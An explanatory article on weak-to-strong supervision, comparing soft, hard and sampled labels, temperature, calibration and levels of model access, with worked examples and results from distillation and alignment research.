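# Weak-to-strong supervision with soft and hard labels under limited model access

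## How does a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and what do black-box and grey-box access mean?

Weak-to-strong supervision trains a more capable model (the strong student) on labels from a less capable one (the weak supervisor, or teacher). A label is the supervisor's answer to a question with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another or which of two chatbot replies is better. The supervisor may return only an answer, a probability for each possible answer, or those probabilities with a measure of how much to trust them. The developer's access to each model determines which of these they can use.

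Weak-to-strong supervision reverses the usual roles in knowledge distillation, where developers train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Researchers study this reversal because humans may have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Companies steer chatbots largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the kinds of output they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run.

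Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had no superhuman model to try this on, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. This setup works with any pair of models and any task that has known answers, and experiments are quick because people don't have to label anything. Most work on supervising capable systems tries to make the human a better judge, for instance by having one model criticise another's output. This setup instead leaves the supervisor as weak as it is, so the result depends on how well the large model learns from flawed labels.

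### The three steps

A weak-to-strong experiment starts with a set of questions whose right answers are known. Researchers train a small model on the true labels for part of the set, then run it on questions it was not trained on and keep its predictions, including the mistakes. They then train a large model on those predictions, without any true labels.

Burns and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained, meaning they had completed just the initial phase of learning to predict text. The models spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language datasets recast as two-way classification, a set of chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

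A weak supervisor tends to make mistakes on particular kinds of question. The student can learn this pattern of mistakes, because training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's answers. If the supervisor instead flipped 40% of its answers at random, a student with enough examples could average out the noise.

A weaker model may be able to supervise a stronger one because the stronger model, the student, may already have the abilities the task requires. For example, a model that can write complicated code has plausibly learned during pretraining most of what it needs to judge whether code follows an instruction. The supervisor's labels would then only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities to use, without teaching new ones. In the original experiments, students generally outperformed their supervisors but fell well short of what they could do when trained on true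 labels.

### Performance gap recovered

To say how far short, one needs a comparison, so Burns and colleagues also trained the strong model on true labels and took its score as a ceiling. (In their own numbering this is the third step, since they count the supervisor's training and labelling as one.) The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

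PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 72%, and the same strong model trained on true labels gets 80%. The student closes 12 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the model trained on true labels scores 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

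PGR is a ratio, so it is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a ceiling of 62% instead of 80%, two points of student accuracy would move PGR from 0 to 1, and ordinary test noise can easily be that large. PGR also doesn't show how accurate the student is. A supervisor at 90%, a student at 93% and a ceiling at 95% give 0.6 again, although this student makes a quarter as many mistakes as the one in the example above.

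A more basic difficulty is that PGR requires true labels, which people would lack when supervising a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their students against true labels while developing their methods. As a partial safeguard, they kept GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why supervising a large model with a small one may be easier than supervising a superhuman model with humans. First, a superhuman model will probably have a detailed representation of human behavior, including human error, so it could easily learn to copy its supervisors' mistakes. Today's large models have had much less opportunity to learn how small models go wrong. Second, the large model's pretraining text contained many examples of people performing these same tasks competently, which may make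 the relevant abilities easier to draw out. Superhuman abilities would have no such examples behind them and might be harder to draw out. A high PGR (performance gap recovered) in these experiments may therefore somewhat overstate how well human supervision would work on superhuman models.

### One example, three labels

Suppose the task is to sort news items into business, sport and politics, and one item reads: "The club's owner has sold his stake to a state investment fund." A supervisor could label it in any of these ways:

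- Hard label: business.
- Soft label: business 0.55, sport 0.35, politics 0.10.
- Soft label with an uncertainty estimate: the same three numbers, plus the observation that five copies of the supervisor, each trained on a different sample of the data, put "business" anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80.

The spread in the last case matters because 0.55 can have different causes. If all five copies had given values between 0.53 and 0.57, the most likely explanation would be that the item falls between categories. A spread from 0.30 to 0.80 suggests that the supervisor has learned little about items of this kind, and that the 0.55 depends partly on which training examples it happened to get.

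A hard label is usually the supervisor's most probable class, which for this item is always "business". A sampled label is a hard label drawn at random from the supervisor's probabilities, so it would be "sport" about 35% of the time. One draw is noisier than the most probable class, but the frequencies over many draws approach the soft label.

The kind of label also determines the loss that the student's training minimises. *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions, in which p(k) is the supervisor's probability for class k and q(k) is the student's. With a hard label y, training minimises −log q(y), which depends only on the probability the student gives to the supervisor's answer. With a soft label, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(k) log[p(k)/q(k)], which is zero only when the student matches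 the supervisor on every class. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4 to supervise smaller students of seven billion parameters, but the definitions are the same whichever model is stronger.

Probabilities themselves come from logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each class. The model exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that they add up to 1, an operation known as the softmax. With a temperature T, the formula is:

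p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(k) is the logit for class k and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2.00, 1.55 and 0.30 at temperature 1 give the soft label above. At temperature 2 the same logits give 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19, a flatter label with the classes in the same order.

A supervisor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 70% of the labels it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Calibration can only be assessed across many labels. The supervisor with 60% accuracy in the earlier example would be calibrated if it gave each of its answers a probability of 0.6 and badly overconfident if it gave 0.95, but its hard labels could be identical in both cases. A supervisor can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless, as when it gives 50% to every question in a set of yes/no questions where half the answers are yes.

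### Access to each model

A developer's access to a model can range from seeing only its decisions, to seeing the probabilities of its few most likely outputs, the full set of probabilities, the logits, and finally the weights and internal activations. How useful each level of access is depends on whether the model is the supervisor, from which the developer wants labels, or the student, whose behaviour the developer wants to change.

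| What the developer sees | What the supervisor can then provide | What the developer can then do with the student |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions or text | Hard or sampled labels | Put the supervisor's labels in the prompt, or choose among several answers |
| Top few probabilities | Soft labels with the tail missing | Re-rank the answers on the list |
| All probabilities | Complete soft labels, at any temperature | Adjust the whole output distribution |
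| Logits | The same, plus the overall level of the scores | The same adjustments, made on the scores directly |
| Weights and activations | All of the above, plus uncertainty estimates that need retraining or internal signals | Fine-tune it on the labels |

Logits add little information beyond a full set of probabilities. The probabilities determine each example's logits except for a constant added to all of them, and the training objectives above don't use that constant. Changing the temperature doesn't require logits either, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect.

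Access to weights matters far more for the student than for the supervisor, because the third step of the standard procedure is to fine-tune the student. A developer without the student's weights cannot do this unless the provider fine-tunes the model on request. Burns and colleagues had full access to both models. A company that trains its own small classifier and rents a frontier model has full access to the supervisor but may get only text from the student. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, who provide decisions and at best a rough statement of confidence.

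Papers use the usual names for these levels inconsistently. For Chen and colleagues, a black-box teacher gives only text, and a student that learns from the teacher's output distribution is already doing white-box distillation. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which adapts image classifiers to unfamiliar data, calls its setting strictly black-box although the interface returns a probability for every class. It keeps "gray-box" for methods that need a model's intermediate features. Its own method cannot run on an interface that returns only text.

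"Grey-box" can also refer to what an attacker knows about a model's training. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on fine-tuned medical chatbots. Its grey-box attacker knows the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the training set, and has a similar dataset. The attack builds on this knowledge, but the only information it takes from the target model is word frequencies in generated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the levels in the table. It detects what fine-tuning has changed in a model by comparing the model's logits with those of the original, and distinguishes this from methods that need the model's internals.

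From here on, black-box access means seeing only a model's decisions or generated text. Grey-box access adds some or all of its output probabilities or logits, and white-box access adds its weights and internal activations. These terms don't cover knowledge of how the model was trained. By these definitions, Zhang and colleagues have grey-box access to their classifier, while the attacker that Huang and colleagues call grey-box has black-box access plus background knowledge.

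### What commercial interfaces return

Grey-box access to the best-known language models was already hard to get in autumn 2026, although OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, describes it. A developer can request log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position. These are natural logarithms, so −0.69 stands for a probability of one half. A token outside the top 20 gets the placeholder value −9999.0. The top 20 are usually enough for a classification task with a handful of one-word answers, because the developer can read off the probabilities of the permitted answers and rescale them to add up to 1. The developer can also add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling, and so change the output distribution without seeing all of it.

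According to the same page, support for these settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which generate a stretch of working before they answer. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes having to drop the setting when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and a reply says the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. These are users' accounts, and OpenAI may have changed the rule since. If it still holds, developers can't avoid it on the newest models by turning reasoning off. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cannot run without reasoning. GPT-4o, where the developer had been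 able to use the setting, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

Even if OpenAI returned the answer probabilities, reasoning would make them harder to use as soft labels. The probability of a final answer is conditional on the reasoning before it, which OpenAI does not show. A model could switch between answers for several hundred tokens, settle on "business", and then print the word with a probability close to 1. Used as a soft label, that probability would badly overstate the model's confidence. Asking the question many times and counting the answers would give a better estimate, but it would cost many times as much.

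Other companies' interfaces provide less access. Anthropic runs a layer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, mainly for testing its Claude models, and *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the settings for log probabilities and logit bias as "Ignored". The layer silently drops most unsupported settings, so a developer who requests probabilities may get an ordinary answer and no error. Google's equivalent for Gemini did return an error, which Jiri_Podivin posted on Google's developer forum in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* no later than December 2025. The reply was that Gemini did not yet support log probabilities through that interface.

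Access is often less restricted outside the large chat services. Clarifai, the commercial image-recognition service on which Zhang and colleagues tested their method, returns class probabilities, and anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model has full access to it, including its activations. A weak supervisor is often an open-weight model or one that the developer trained, so its soft labels are frequently available. Access to the strong student tends to be more restricted.

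## What does a soft label tell the student that a hard label does not?

A soft label gives the student a probability to aim for, while a hard label pushes it towards certainty in one class. The difference comes from the gradient, which determines how training changes the student's logits. With two classes the student needs only one logit, z, which it turns into a probability for one of them, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the label gives that class the probability p, the cross-entropy loss is:

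L = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

For a soft label, this differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so the two have the same gradient. The derivative of q with respect to z is q(1 − q), which gives:

dL/dz = −p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q − p

Training raises z when the gradient, q − p, is negative and lowers z when it is positive, so with a soft label it settles at q = p. A hard label sets p to 1 or 0, and no finite logit then makes the gradient zero, so training never settles. With more classes, each logit has its own gradient, q(k) − p(k), as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) showed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*.

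### Sampled labels and most-probable-class labels

Suppose the supervisor gives a class probability p = 0.7 and the student currently gives it q = 0.6. The soft label's gradient is −0.1, which slightly raises the student's probability. A hard label sampled from the supervisor's distribution gives −0.4 with probability 0.7 and +0.6 with probability 0.3, which also averages −0.1. Its variance is p(1 − p) = 0.21, so a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.46, more than four times the size of the average gradient. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.046. A hard label that always names the most probable class gives −0.4 every time. It has no sampling noise, but it trains the student towards q = 1 instead of 0.7, and collecting more such labels doesn't correct this.

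*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) uses the law of total variance to explain why soft labels have lower variance. Part of the variation in the loss comes from which examples are in the training set, and part comes from which label is sampled for each example. Soft labels remove the second part. This result assumes that the soft label gives the true probability of each class, which a supervisor can only estimate. If a weak supervisor's estimate is wrong, its soft label still passes that error to the student, with less noise.

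*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) derives how fast a student can approach its supervisor's probabilities with each kind of label. The analysis assumes S possible inputs, A classes, n labelled examples and a student that learns about each input separately. The best achievable error shrinks as √(SA/n) with sampled hard labels, as SA/n if the supervisor also reveals the probability of the class it drew, and as S/n with full soft labels. For 100 inputs, 10 classes and a target error of 0.1, that means roughly 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. The result doesn't depend on which model is more capable, but the error measures distance from the supervisor, and a strong student should ideally do better than its supervisor.

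Knowing the probability of the drawn class helps the student only with a suitable loss. Zhao and Zhu prove that the obvious method, multiplying each sampled label's loss by that probability, makes the student converge to the squares of the supervisor's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If the supervisor gave two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the student would give them about 0.84 and 0.16. Zhao and Zhu avoid this by using a squared-error loss on the logits.

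Labels that contain only the top few probabilities have a similar bias. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of 300 million parameters on the outputs of a three-billion-parameter teacher. When the labels kept the teacher's 12 most probable tokens at each position, the student's gradient was 58° away from the gradient with full soft labels. With the top 300 tokens, it was 30° away. When the tokens were instead drawn at random from the teacher's distribution, with an average of 12 distinct tokens, the gradient was within 4°. With only the top three tokens, the student's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 10.6%, compared with 0.7% with full soft labels.

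The teacher was the larger model here, but the bias comes from the loss and would also affect a strong student. Training on a truncated list pushes the probability of every missing token towards zero and scales up the rest. A hard label is the extreme case because it keeps only the most probable class.

### Ten similar items

Hard labels also discard the supervisor's confidence, which matters when the student learns from many similar examples at once. Suppose there are two classes and ten items of the same class, so alike that the student must give them all one common probability. The summed gradient is zero when that probability equals the average of the ten labels. Whether the average is right depends on where the supervisor is confident:

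| | Supervisor's probability for the true class | Average soft label | Hard votes for and against the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.95 on four items, 0.45 on six | 0.65 (right) | 4 to 6 (wrong) |
| Case B | 0.55 on six items, 0.05 on four | 0.35 (wrong) | 6 to 4 (right) |

In Case A the supervisor is wrong on six items out of ten, but only by a small margin, and it is confident on the four it gets right. Each confident label is 0.45 away from one half and each doubtful one 0.05, so a confident label counts nine times as much in the average, which falls on the correct side of one half. In Case B the supervisor is right more often, but it is confident only on the items it gets wrong. Soft labels therefore help when the supervisor's confidence tracks correctness and hurt when its errors are confident.

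On average, sampled labels favor the same class as the soft labels. In Case A, drawing one label per item gives an average of 6.5 votes for the true class, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a single round can still favor the wrong class. Weighting each hard label by the supervisor's confidence, an idea behind some of the training losses discussed later, favors the same class as the soft labels in both cases, but by narrower margins. The true class gets a weighted share of 0.54 in Case A and 0.46 in Case B.

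The supervisor in Case A is less accurate than the one in Case B, but it is the better teacher if the student gets soft labels. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, describes a general result that the best teacher for distillation is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true class probabilities, which may not be the most accurate one. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that accuracy is a poor guide in practice too. When they reduced the teacher's error on ImageNet from 30.2% to 23.9%, the error of a fixed small student rose slightly, from 30.6% to 31.0%. They attribute this to the student lacking the capacity to imitate the larger teachers. That explanation doesn't apply to a strong student, so their result is weak evidence about weak-to-strong supervision.

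The example also assumes that the student treats the ten items alike. A strong student may be able to tell them apart, and if it trains long enough, it can learn each item's label separately. In Case A, it would then be wrong on the same six items as its supervisor.

### Temperature

Dividing the supervisor's logits by a temperature T changes how much of the label goes to the most probable class. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives the example of a label of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, which a temperature of 3 turns into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. Other temperatures give:

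| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Approaching infinity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

As the temperature T approaches 0, the soft label becomes a hard label for the most probable class, and as T grows, it approaches a uniform distribution. The student can still learn from a nearly uniform label because Hinton and colleagues apply the same temperature to the student during training and set it back to 1 afterwards. The gradient on each logit is then (q − p)/T, where q and p are the student's and the supervisor's probabilities for that class. When T is large compared with the logits, this is approximately (z − v)/(NT²), where z and v are the student's and the supervisor's logits for that class, each set shifted to average zero,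 and N is the number of classes. The student therefore learns to copy the supervisor's logits. The gradient is tiny, but multiplying the loss by T² restores its size.

Raising the temperature gives confident labels more weight relative to doubtful ones, even when the confident labels are wrong. In the ten-item example, the logits are about ±2.94 for the confident labels and ±0.20 for the doubtful ones. A confident label therefore counts nine times as much as a doubtful one at temperature 1, and about 15 times as much near the upper limit. Lowering the temperature moves the result towards the hard vote. Below a temperature of about 0.12, Case B comes out right but Case A comes out wrong. No single temperature works for both, so the developer has to know whether the supervisor's confident labels can be trusted.

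The best temperature also depends on the student. Hinton and colleagues distilled a large network that recognised handwritten digits into smaller ones. When the student had at least 300 units in each of its two layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were best. Their explanation is that lower temperatures let the student ignore very negative logits, which the teacher's training barely constrains and which may be mostly noise. A strong student has spare capacity, but it may still do better without a weak supervisor's noise. Temperature also affects how much the labels leak about the supervisor's training data.

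### What the losing classes add

With many classes, a soft label also ranks the wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues point out that a model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still much more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. When the supervisor is nearly always right, the ratios between these small probabilities can contain most of the information. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. At temperature 1, probabilities this small hardly affect the loss. At temperature 20, which they used in one experiment, and with only these three classes, the label for the first image would be about 0.54 for 2, 0.27 for 3 and 0.19 for 7.

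In a digit-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on hard labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation, but the soft labels still gave the remaining 2s, 5s and 8s varying probabilities of being a 3. The student initially missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias term for "3", which sets its general tendency to give that answer, was far too low. After the researchers corrected that number, using the test set to choose the value, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. Correct hard labels for the remaining digits would have contained no information about what a 3 looks like. However, the teacher was much better than the student, and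 a weak supervisor's ranking of the wrong answers may be less reliable.

A teacher's small size alone may not prevent its soft labels from showing fairly well which classes resemble each other. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) compares the soft labels of smaller and larger image classifiers. The larger classifiers gave more uniform probabilities to the wrong classes, but the highest-scoring classes were nearly the same for both. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from plots of one randomly chosen image per dataset.

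Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit comes from this ranking. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students on the outputs of equally large teachers, and the students became more accurate than the teachers. They split the gradient into a term for the true class and a term for the wrong classes. They argue that the true-class term resembles a weight that makes examples count for more when the teacher is confident. Soft labels could then help even if the probabilities of the wrong classes were meaningless. The resemblance is loose, because a weighted hard label still pushes the student towards certainty, while the soft-label gradient q − p does not.

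Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, put the emphasis on the other classes. They build a soft label by mixing a hard label with some further distribution over the classes, and measure its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. With the best mixture as the reference point, the divergence splits into two parts:

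divergence = (1 − p*) × (error in the relative shares of the other classes) + (error in the probability of the labelled class)

Here p* is the true probability of the hard-labelled class. The added distribution affects only the error in the relative shares of the other classes, and the mixing weight affects only the error in the labelled class. Suppose the true probabilities for the news item from the previous section are 0.55 for business, 0.35 for sport and 0.10 for politics. A label that gives business 0.55 and divides the rest equally has the right confidence in business, but its divergence is still about 0.07, all of it from the equal split between sport and politics. In their experiments, just naming the one or two most likely alternatives to the hard label improved accuracy, even with the same mixing weight for every example.

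With two classes there is only one alternative, so its share of the remaining probability is always 1. That part of the divergence disappears, and the soft label adds only confidence. The language tasks in Burns and colleagues were all two-way, so any advantage of soft labels there must come from confidence. Such an advantage is possible, since distillation helped on two-class problems in earlier work, which Zhao and Zhu cite as evidence that similarity between classes can't be the whole explanation.

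Matching the supervisor's probabilities can also change how the student responds to images outside its training data. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a teacher on images with randomly altered colours, so that it gave the same answer before and after recolouring 92.5% of the time. A smaller student that never saw altered images gave the same answer 71.3% of the time when trained alone and 82.1% when it also matched the teacher's soft labels. The gain was much smaller with a teacher that had no colour training. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the probabilities show how far each image lies from the teacher's decision boundaries, and that the student learns similar boundaries. They did not test hard labels from the same teacher, so it isn't clear how much of the effect requires probabilities.

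### How label smoothing removes similarity information

The way a developer trains the supervisor can erase the information its soft labels would otherwise carry about the classes it doesn't pick. Label smoothing, a common technique, mixes each true label with a uniform distribution. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for every other class. To match this target exactly, the supervisor must give the true class a logit that exceeds all the others by the same amount, about 4.5, so training pushes it to treat all wrong classes as equally wrong.

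Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing can produce a better model but a worse teacher. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. With smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. The teachers differed in more than smoothing, because the unsmoothed one was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A second experiment, on small photographs in ten classes, varied only the amount of smoothing. Students of the smoothed teachers did no better than students trained with label smoothing and no teacher, and sometimes did worse. Students of the unsmoothed teacher beat that baseline at every temperature tested.

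Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information a teacher's logits carry about which training image was the input. They used 600 images from two classes and the difference between the two corresponding logits. Late in training, the estimate for the network trained with label smoothing was only slightly above log 2, or one bit, which is just enough to identify the class. By then, its soft labels were therefore barely more informative than hard ones.

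Smoothing also improved calibration, reducing the expected calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024 on a task with 100 classes. A developer who chose a supervisor by accuracy and calibration could therefore pick one whose soft labels contain little information about the losing classes.

Researchers have since disputed how general the problem is. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, argue from experiments on images and translation that the case against smoothed teachers is one-sided. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, attribute the conflicting results to temperature, since distillation from a smoothed teacher becomes ineffective at higher temperatures. They recommend using a smoothed teacher with a low temperature.

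The loss of information that Müller and colleagues measured may also not apply to weak supervisors, because they measured it on images the teacher had trained on, whereas a weak supervisor labels new questions. On new images, their smoothed networks still showed a full range of confidence. They also left open what happens when the teacher mislabels many examples, as a weak supervisor normally does.

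### When a wrong distribution teaches the right class

A soft label can be useful even if its most probable class is wrong. Suppose there are ten classes, and for each item the supervisor gives 0.30 to the true class, 0.50 to a wrong class chosen at random, and divides the remaining 0.20 equally among the other eight. Its hard labels are always wrong. But a student that averages the soft labels over many similar items arrives at 0.30 for the true class and about 0.08 for each of the others, so it answers correctly. If the supervisor instead gave the 0.50 to the same wrong class every time, the student would learn the error.

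Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, turn this into a theory. They reduce each soft label to a shortlist of its k most probable classes and define two quantities:

- The unreliability degree, η, is the probability that the true class is missing from the shortlist.
- The ambiguity degree, γ, is the highest probability with which any particular wrong class appears on it.

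One theorem shows that if γ < 1 − η/(1 − η), the best possible student trained on these labels is also the best possible classifier. For example, if the true class is missing 20% of the time, each wrong class must appear on fewer than 75% of the shortlists. Another theorem shows that if η + γ < 1, a student with enough examples can get its error arbitrarily low. In the ten-class example with k = 2, η is 0 and γ is 1/9, so both conditions hold. If the same wrong class is on top every time, γ rises to 1 and both conditions fail.

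The proofs assume a student that only has to choose some class from each shortlist, whereas the training described above uses cross-entropy. Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the idea works with ordinary networks. They trained teachers with less than 30% accuracy on the ten-class photographs, and the students reached about 90%, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on true labels. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, teachers with 31% to 34% accuracy produced students with between roughly 40% and 60%, compared with 72.5% for a model trained on true labels.

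These teachers were deliberately trained to be inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues used the true labels to penalise them for ranking the right class first, to return that class to the shortlist whenever it dropped off, and to randomise the wrong classes listed with it. The teachers had in effect learned the right answers and learned not to rank them first. The results show that accuracy can badly understate how much information soft labels contain, but they don't show that an ordinary weak supervisor's labels contain as much.

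Another of their experiments is more informative about ordinary errors because they generated the shortlists by a fixed rule and varied unreliability and ambiguity separately. On the ten-class photographs, students reached 94.0% accuracy with both set to 0.1. Raising unreliability to 0.5, so that half the shortlists lacked the true class, lowered accuracy by only two points, while raising ambiguity to 0.5 instead lowered it by nine. A supervisor that keeps confusing the same two classes may therefore harm the student more than one that often misses the answer in varied ways, and weak supervisors tend to make consistent mistakes.

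The theory offers little for two-class tasks. The shortlist must be shorter than the full list of classes, so it can hold only the supervisor's top choice, and the soft label reduces to a hard one. If the supervisor is wrong equally often on both classes, the condition η + γ < 1 only requires it to be right more than half the time.

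## Do soft labels work better than hard labels in experiments?

When a good teacher or a group of people supplies the labels, soft labels have mostly matched or beaten hard ones. Few experiments compare the two with a weak supervisor and a strong student. In the clearest one, on a text-generation task, soft labels did much better, but they came partly from the student itself. The experiments that started the field used different kinds of labels for different tasks, so they don't show which kind works better.

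### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their 22 two-way language tasks. For chess puzzles, they used the supervisor's most probable move as a hard label. The remaining task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They used soft labels here too, computing a probability from the difference between the supervisor's scores for the two replies.

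| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's label | Soft, two classes | Hard, one move | Soft, two classes |
| Student's training | Up to 2 passes through the data, with early stopping | 5 passes | 1 pass |
| PGR | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some pairs of similar size | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
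| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | Little improvement |

Comparing the language tasks, which used soft labels, with chess, which used hard labels, is not enough to show that soft labels work better or that their advantage grows with student size. Reward modelling also used soft labels, but had poor results even when the student and supervisor were close in size. The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to labels. A chess student has to write out one move from the dozens that may be legal, while a language student chooses between two classes. The GPT-4 models had also seen many chess games in pretraining, and some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning.

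The task alone can change PGR a great deal. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same three small models to supervise the same student, Qwen-7B, on two sets of questions that asked whether a proposed answer was correct. PGR for the three supervisors was 0.50, 0.54 and 0.42 on science exam questions, and 0.08, 0.22 and 0.16 on questions about everyday situations.

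The supervisor's accuracy also matters. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) varied how long they trained the final layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and used each version to supervise the same stronger model. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. The difference between language and chess in the original experiments could therefore come from the task, the supervisors' accuracy, the training schedule or the labels, and the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

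Burns and colleagues report that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so the supervisors' confidence tended to track correctness, as in Case A of the ten-item example. This suggests that soft labels should help. Burns and colleagues also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. It is a crude test of how useful confidence is, because it discards at least 80% of the data, whereas soft labels keep every example.

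### Labels with equal accuracy and different errors

Burns and colleagues also tested whether label accuracy determines how good the student is, and found that it doesn't. They started from true labels and flipped just enough of them to match a weak supervisor's error rate. In different versions they flipped:

- random examples
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
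- the examples on which that strong model was most confidently right

PGR varied widely across these label sets, although all had the same accuracy. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students quickly learned to reproduce them. With a real weak supervisor, students often improved at first and then began to reproduce its mistakes. The flipped labels were hard while the real supervisor's were soft, so only the comparisons among the flipped sets isolate the effect of the errors.

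A simpler experiment tested what happens when a student can reproduce its supervisor exactly. The supervisors and students were linear classifiers trained on the internal representation that a mid-sized GPT-4-family model produces for science questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the students used more, so a student could compute anything its supervisor could. The supervisors labelled 13,000 questions with hard labels. The students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means that they had learned some of the supervisors' mistakes.

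When the researchers replaced these labels with true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. The researchers also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor, so training had removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's consistent mistakes.

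Burns and colleagues then made the supervisor trivial for language models to imitate by including its answer in every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the unmodified tasks to 0.002. A stronger student may therefore barely outperform its supervisor if it can easily predict the supervisor's answers.

These results matter for comparing label forms because converting a soft label into a hard one also changes the errors. Suppose a calibrated supervisor gives its preferred class a probability of 0.7 on every question. Labels that name the most probable class are right 70% of the time and repeat the supervisor's errors. Sampled labels are right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but the additional errors are random and average out over many similar examples. The less accurate labels could therefore produce a student that is equally good and better calibrated. A fair comparison must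 use labels from the same supervisor and judge them by the student's results, because label accuracy can be misleading.

### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with models that anyone can download. Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) supervised Llama 3 8B (eight billion). The group tested 25 datasets and set aside four on which the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. PGR was positive on all the remaining 21.

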